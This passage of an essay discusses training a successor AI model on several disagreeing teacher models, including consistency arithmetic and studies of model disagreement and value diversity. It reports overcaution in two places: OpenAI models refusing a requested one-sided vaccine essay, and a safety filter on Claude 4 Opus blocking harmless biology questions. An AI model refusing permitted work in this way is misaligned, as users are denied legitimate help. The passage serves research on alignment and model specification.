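The developer could also leave some questions open by requiring a larger majority. With k propositions, the accepted ones are consistent if each needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts them all, and that member's views are consistent. Here k is 3, so all three teachers would have to accept a proposition, and the group would reach no verdict on any of them.

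Factual questions can produce the same pattern. But if independent teachers are better than chance on each proposition, their majority answers become more likely to be true, and therefore consistent with one another, as the group grows. If teachers differ in their values and have no shared truth to converge on, adding more teachers in the same proportions doesn't remove the contradiction.

A student that perfectly learned an equal mixture of these teachers would accept p with probability 2/3, q with probability 2/3, and "p and q" with probability 1/3. If it were asked about each proposition in a separate conversation and always gave its most likely answer, it would repeat the majority's contradiction. If it instead sampled each answer, its answers would conflict about 48% of the time (13/27).

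If each training example contained all three judgements together, the student would instead learn that a text accepting p and rejecting q also rejects "p and q". Its answers would then be consistent within a conversation, but it could agree with teacher A in one conversation and teacher B in the next.

These are predictions about a perfect imitator. None of the experiments described here trained a student on teachers that disagreed in this way. A capable model might use its knowledge of logic to resolve the contradiction, but the mixture would not determine whether the model wrote the letter.

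### What disagreement can show

Disagreement among teachers is useful even if their errors are not independent, because two incompatible answers cannot both match the same standard, however closely related the teachers are.

Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement among OpenAI's own models was a sign of problems in OpenAI's specification. When they compared five of these models, the AI judges found fault with all five responses in 0.7% of the cases where the models disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Some of these cases showed conflicts between principles, such as assuming users have good intentions and withholding information that could be dangerous. A developer could have people settle such conflicts before training a successor.

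This method misses questions where the models agree. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the specification, which tells models to present any point of view when asked, though it also tells them to be accurate.

Models also agree on some questions that divide people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested how models choose which patient should receive a transplant, and found that they tended to settle on one recommendation even where people persistently disagreed. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but not always in the cases where people did. A developer looking for open questions therefore needs to know where people disagree, as well as where models do.

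Training on several teachers could preserve some reasonable differences in values that a single teacher would lose. But it would preserve them in the proportions found among the teachers, which may be quite unlike those found among people. Russo and colleagues brought models closer to human judgements by giving them sets of values drawn from people's own explanations of similar dilemmas. This improved the match by 64% and made the values that models mentioned 13% more diverse. The added variety came from human data, so a developer could use this method with a single teacher.

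Reward training might then remove the variety again. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that reward models matched these ratings less well when people's preferences differed. Averaging can also hide disagreement. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that one moderate answer may conceal several groups with incompatible values. For example, a compromise letter that keeps interrupting the father's voice with disclaimers might satisfy neither those who want the letter nor those who object to it.

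### One character from several teachers

A successor may need a single coherent character, which a mixture of teachers could blur. Users need to know what to expect from an assistant, and inconsistency can be dangerous. Suppose one teacher in three would help with a harmful request, and the student learns the mixture exactly. The student will help a third of the time, so a user who asks in five separate conversations has an 87% chance of getting help at least once. On requests like this, a developer should choose one policy and train every copy to follow it.

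But using a single developer's models does not guarantee coherence. Zhang and colleagues found 9,245 varied requests on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed strongly. Some of the disagreement arose because an additional safety filter on Opus blocked harmless questions about biology.

A developer can also consult several teachers without making the successor imitate all of them. The teachers could identify contested questions, people could decide how the successor should handle each one, and training could teach those decisions consistently. For some questions, people might decide that the successor should explain the main views and leave the choice to the user. A successor that does this can still have a coherent character, just as a person with firm values can accept that others reasonably disagree. But if people decide badly, training will copy their mistake into every instance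 of the successor, and the teachers' differences will no longer be there to expose it.
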